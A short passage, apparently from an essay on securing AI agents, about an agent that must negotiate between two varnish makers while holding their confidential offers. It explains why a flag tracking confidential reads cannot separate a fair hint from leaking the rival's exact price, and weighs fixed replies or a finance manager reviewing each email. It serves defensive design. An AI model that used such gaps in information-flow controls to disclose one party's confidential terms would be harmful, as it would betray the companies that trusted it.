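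Negotiation is harder. Suppose the company wants an agent to compare confidential offers from two varnish makers and ask each for a better price. The agent has to read both offers and write to both companies, and even "Your offer is too high" reveals something about the other offer. A flag showing that the agent has read confidential information would be on for every email, so it couldn't distinguish a fair hint from a disclosure of the rival's exact price. The company could restrict the agent to a few fixed replies or have the finance manager read each email before it goes out.
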